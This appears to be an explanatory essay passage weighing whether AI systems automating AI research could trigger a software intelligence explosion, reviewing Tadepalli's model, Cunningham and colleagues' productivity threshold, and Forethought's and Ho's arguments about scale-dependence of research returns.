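Some researchers expect AI systems to take over AI research and set off a software intelligence explosion. The systems would improve their own algorithms, the improved systems would do research faster, and progress would keep accelerating even without more chips. This could happen only if research brings large gains at a fixed amount of compute.

If growing training budgets produced much of the past progress, forecasters have probably attributed too much of it to research effort. Epoch AI points out in its newsletter that existing models of an intelligence explosion account for research effort, and sometimes the compute for experiments, but not the growth of training runs. Correcting this would lower the estimated return to research and make an explosion look less likely.

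Tadepalli's model is very sensitive to such a correction. In his model, an explosion requires the return on efficiency to be above 1, meaning that each doubling of total research effort must more than double the AI research labor that a fixed stock of chips supplies. His central estimate is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The return is proportional to the measured growth rate of efficiency, so if rising budgets caused even 7% of that growth, the central estimate would fall to just under 1. If they caused half of it, the estimate would be about 0.5.

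An explosion occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. It occurred in none of the 20% of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the 20% with the fastest. He leaves out the possibility that a shortage of compute for training or experiments would hold research back, so the true chance of an explosion may be lower.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would sustain itself only if each one-point rise in Epoch AI's capability index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents arrived, which is below that threshold, but they think it has been rising.

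Scale-dependence can also make an explosion seem more likely. Forethought suggests that each range of budgets may have its own set of useful methods. If so, slow progress at 10^18 FLOP would be a poor guide to what AI researchers could find with runs of 10^27 FLOP, or 10^32 after another large build-up. Better data could also help. Ho raises the possibility that better practice problems for reinforcement learning might be enough to cause an explosion. Some earlier analyses also assume progress of 3x a year, and Ho's figure of 10x would raise their estimates of the return to research.

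Ho still considers an explosion less likely than he did before he looked into scale-dependence. If methods that greatly improve models at the same training compute were easy to find, he would expect people to have found them already. But people had less reason to search for them while training budgets were growing about fourfold a year. AIs doing research with a fixed stock of chips would have to search for such methods, and they might be much better at it than people are.
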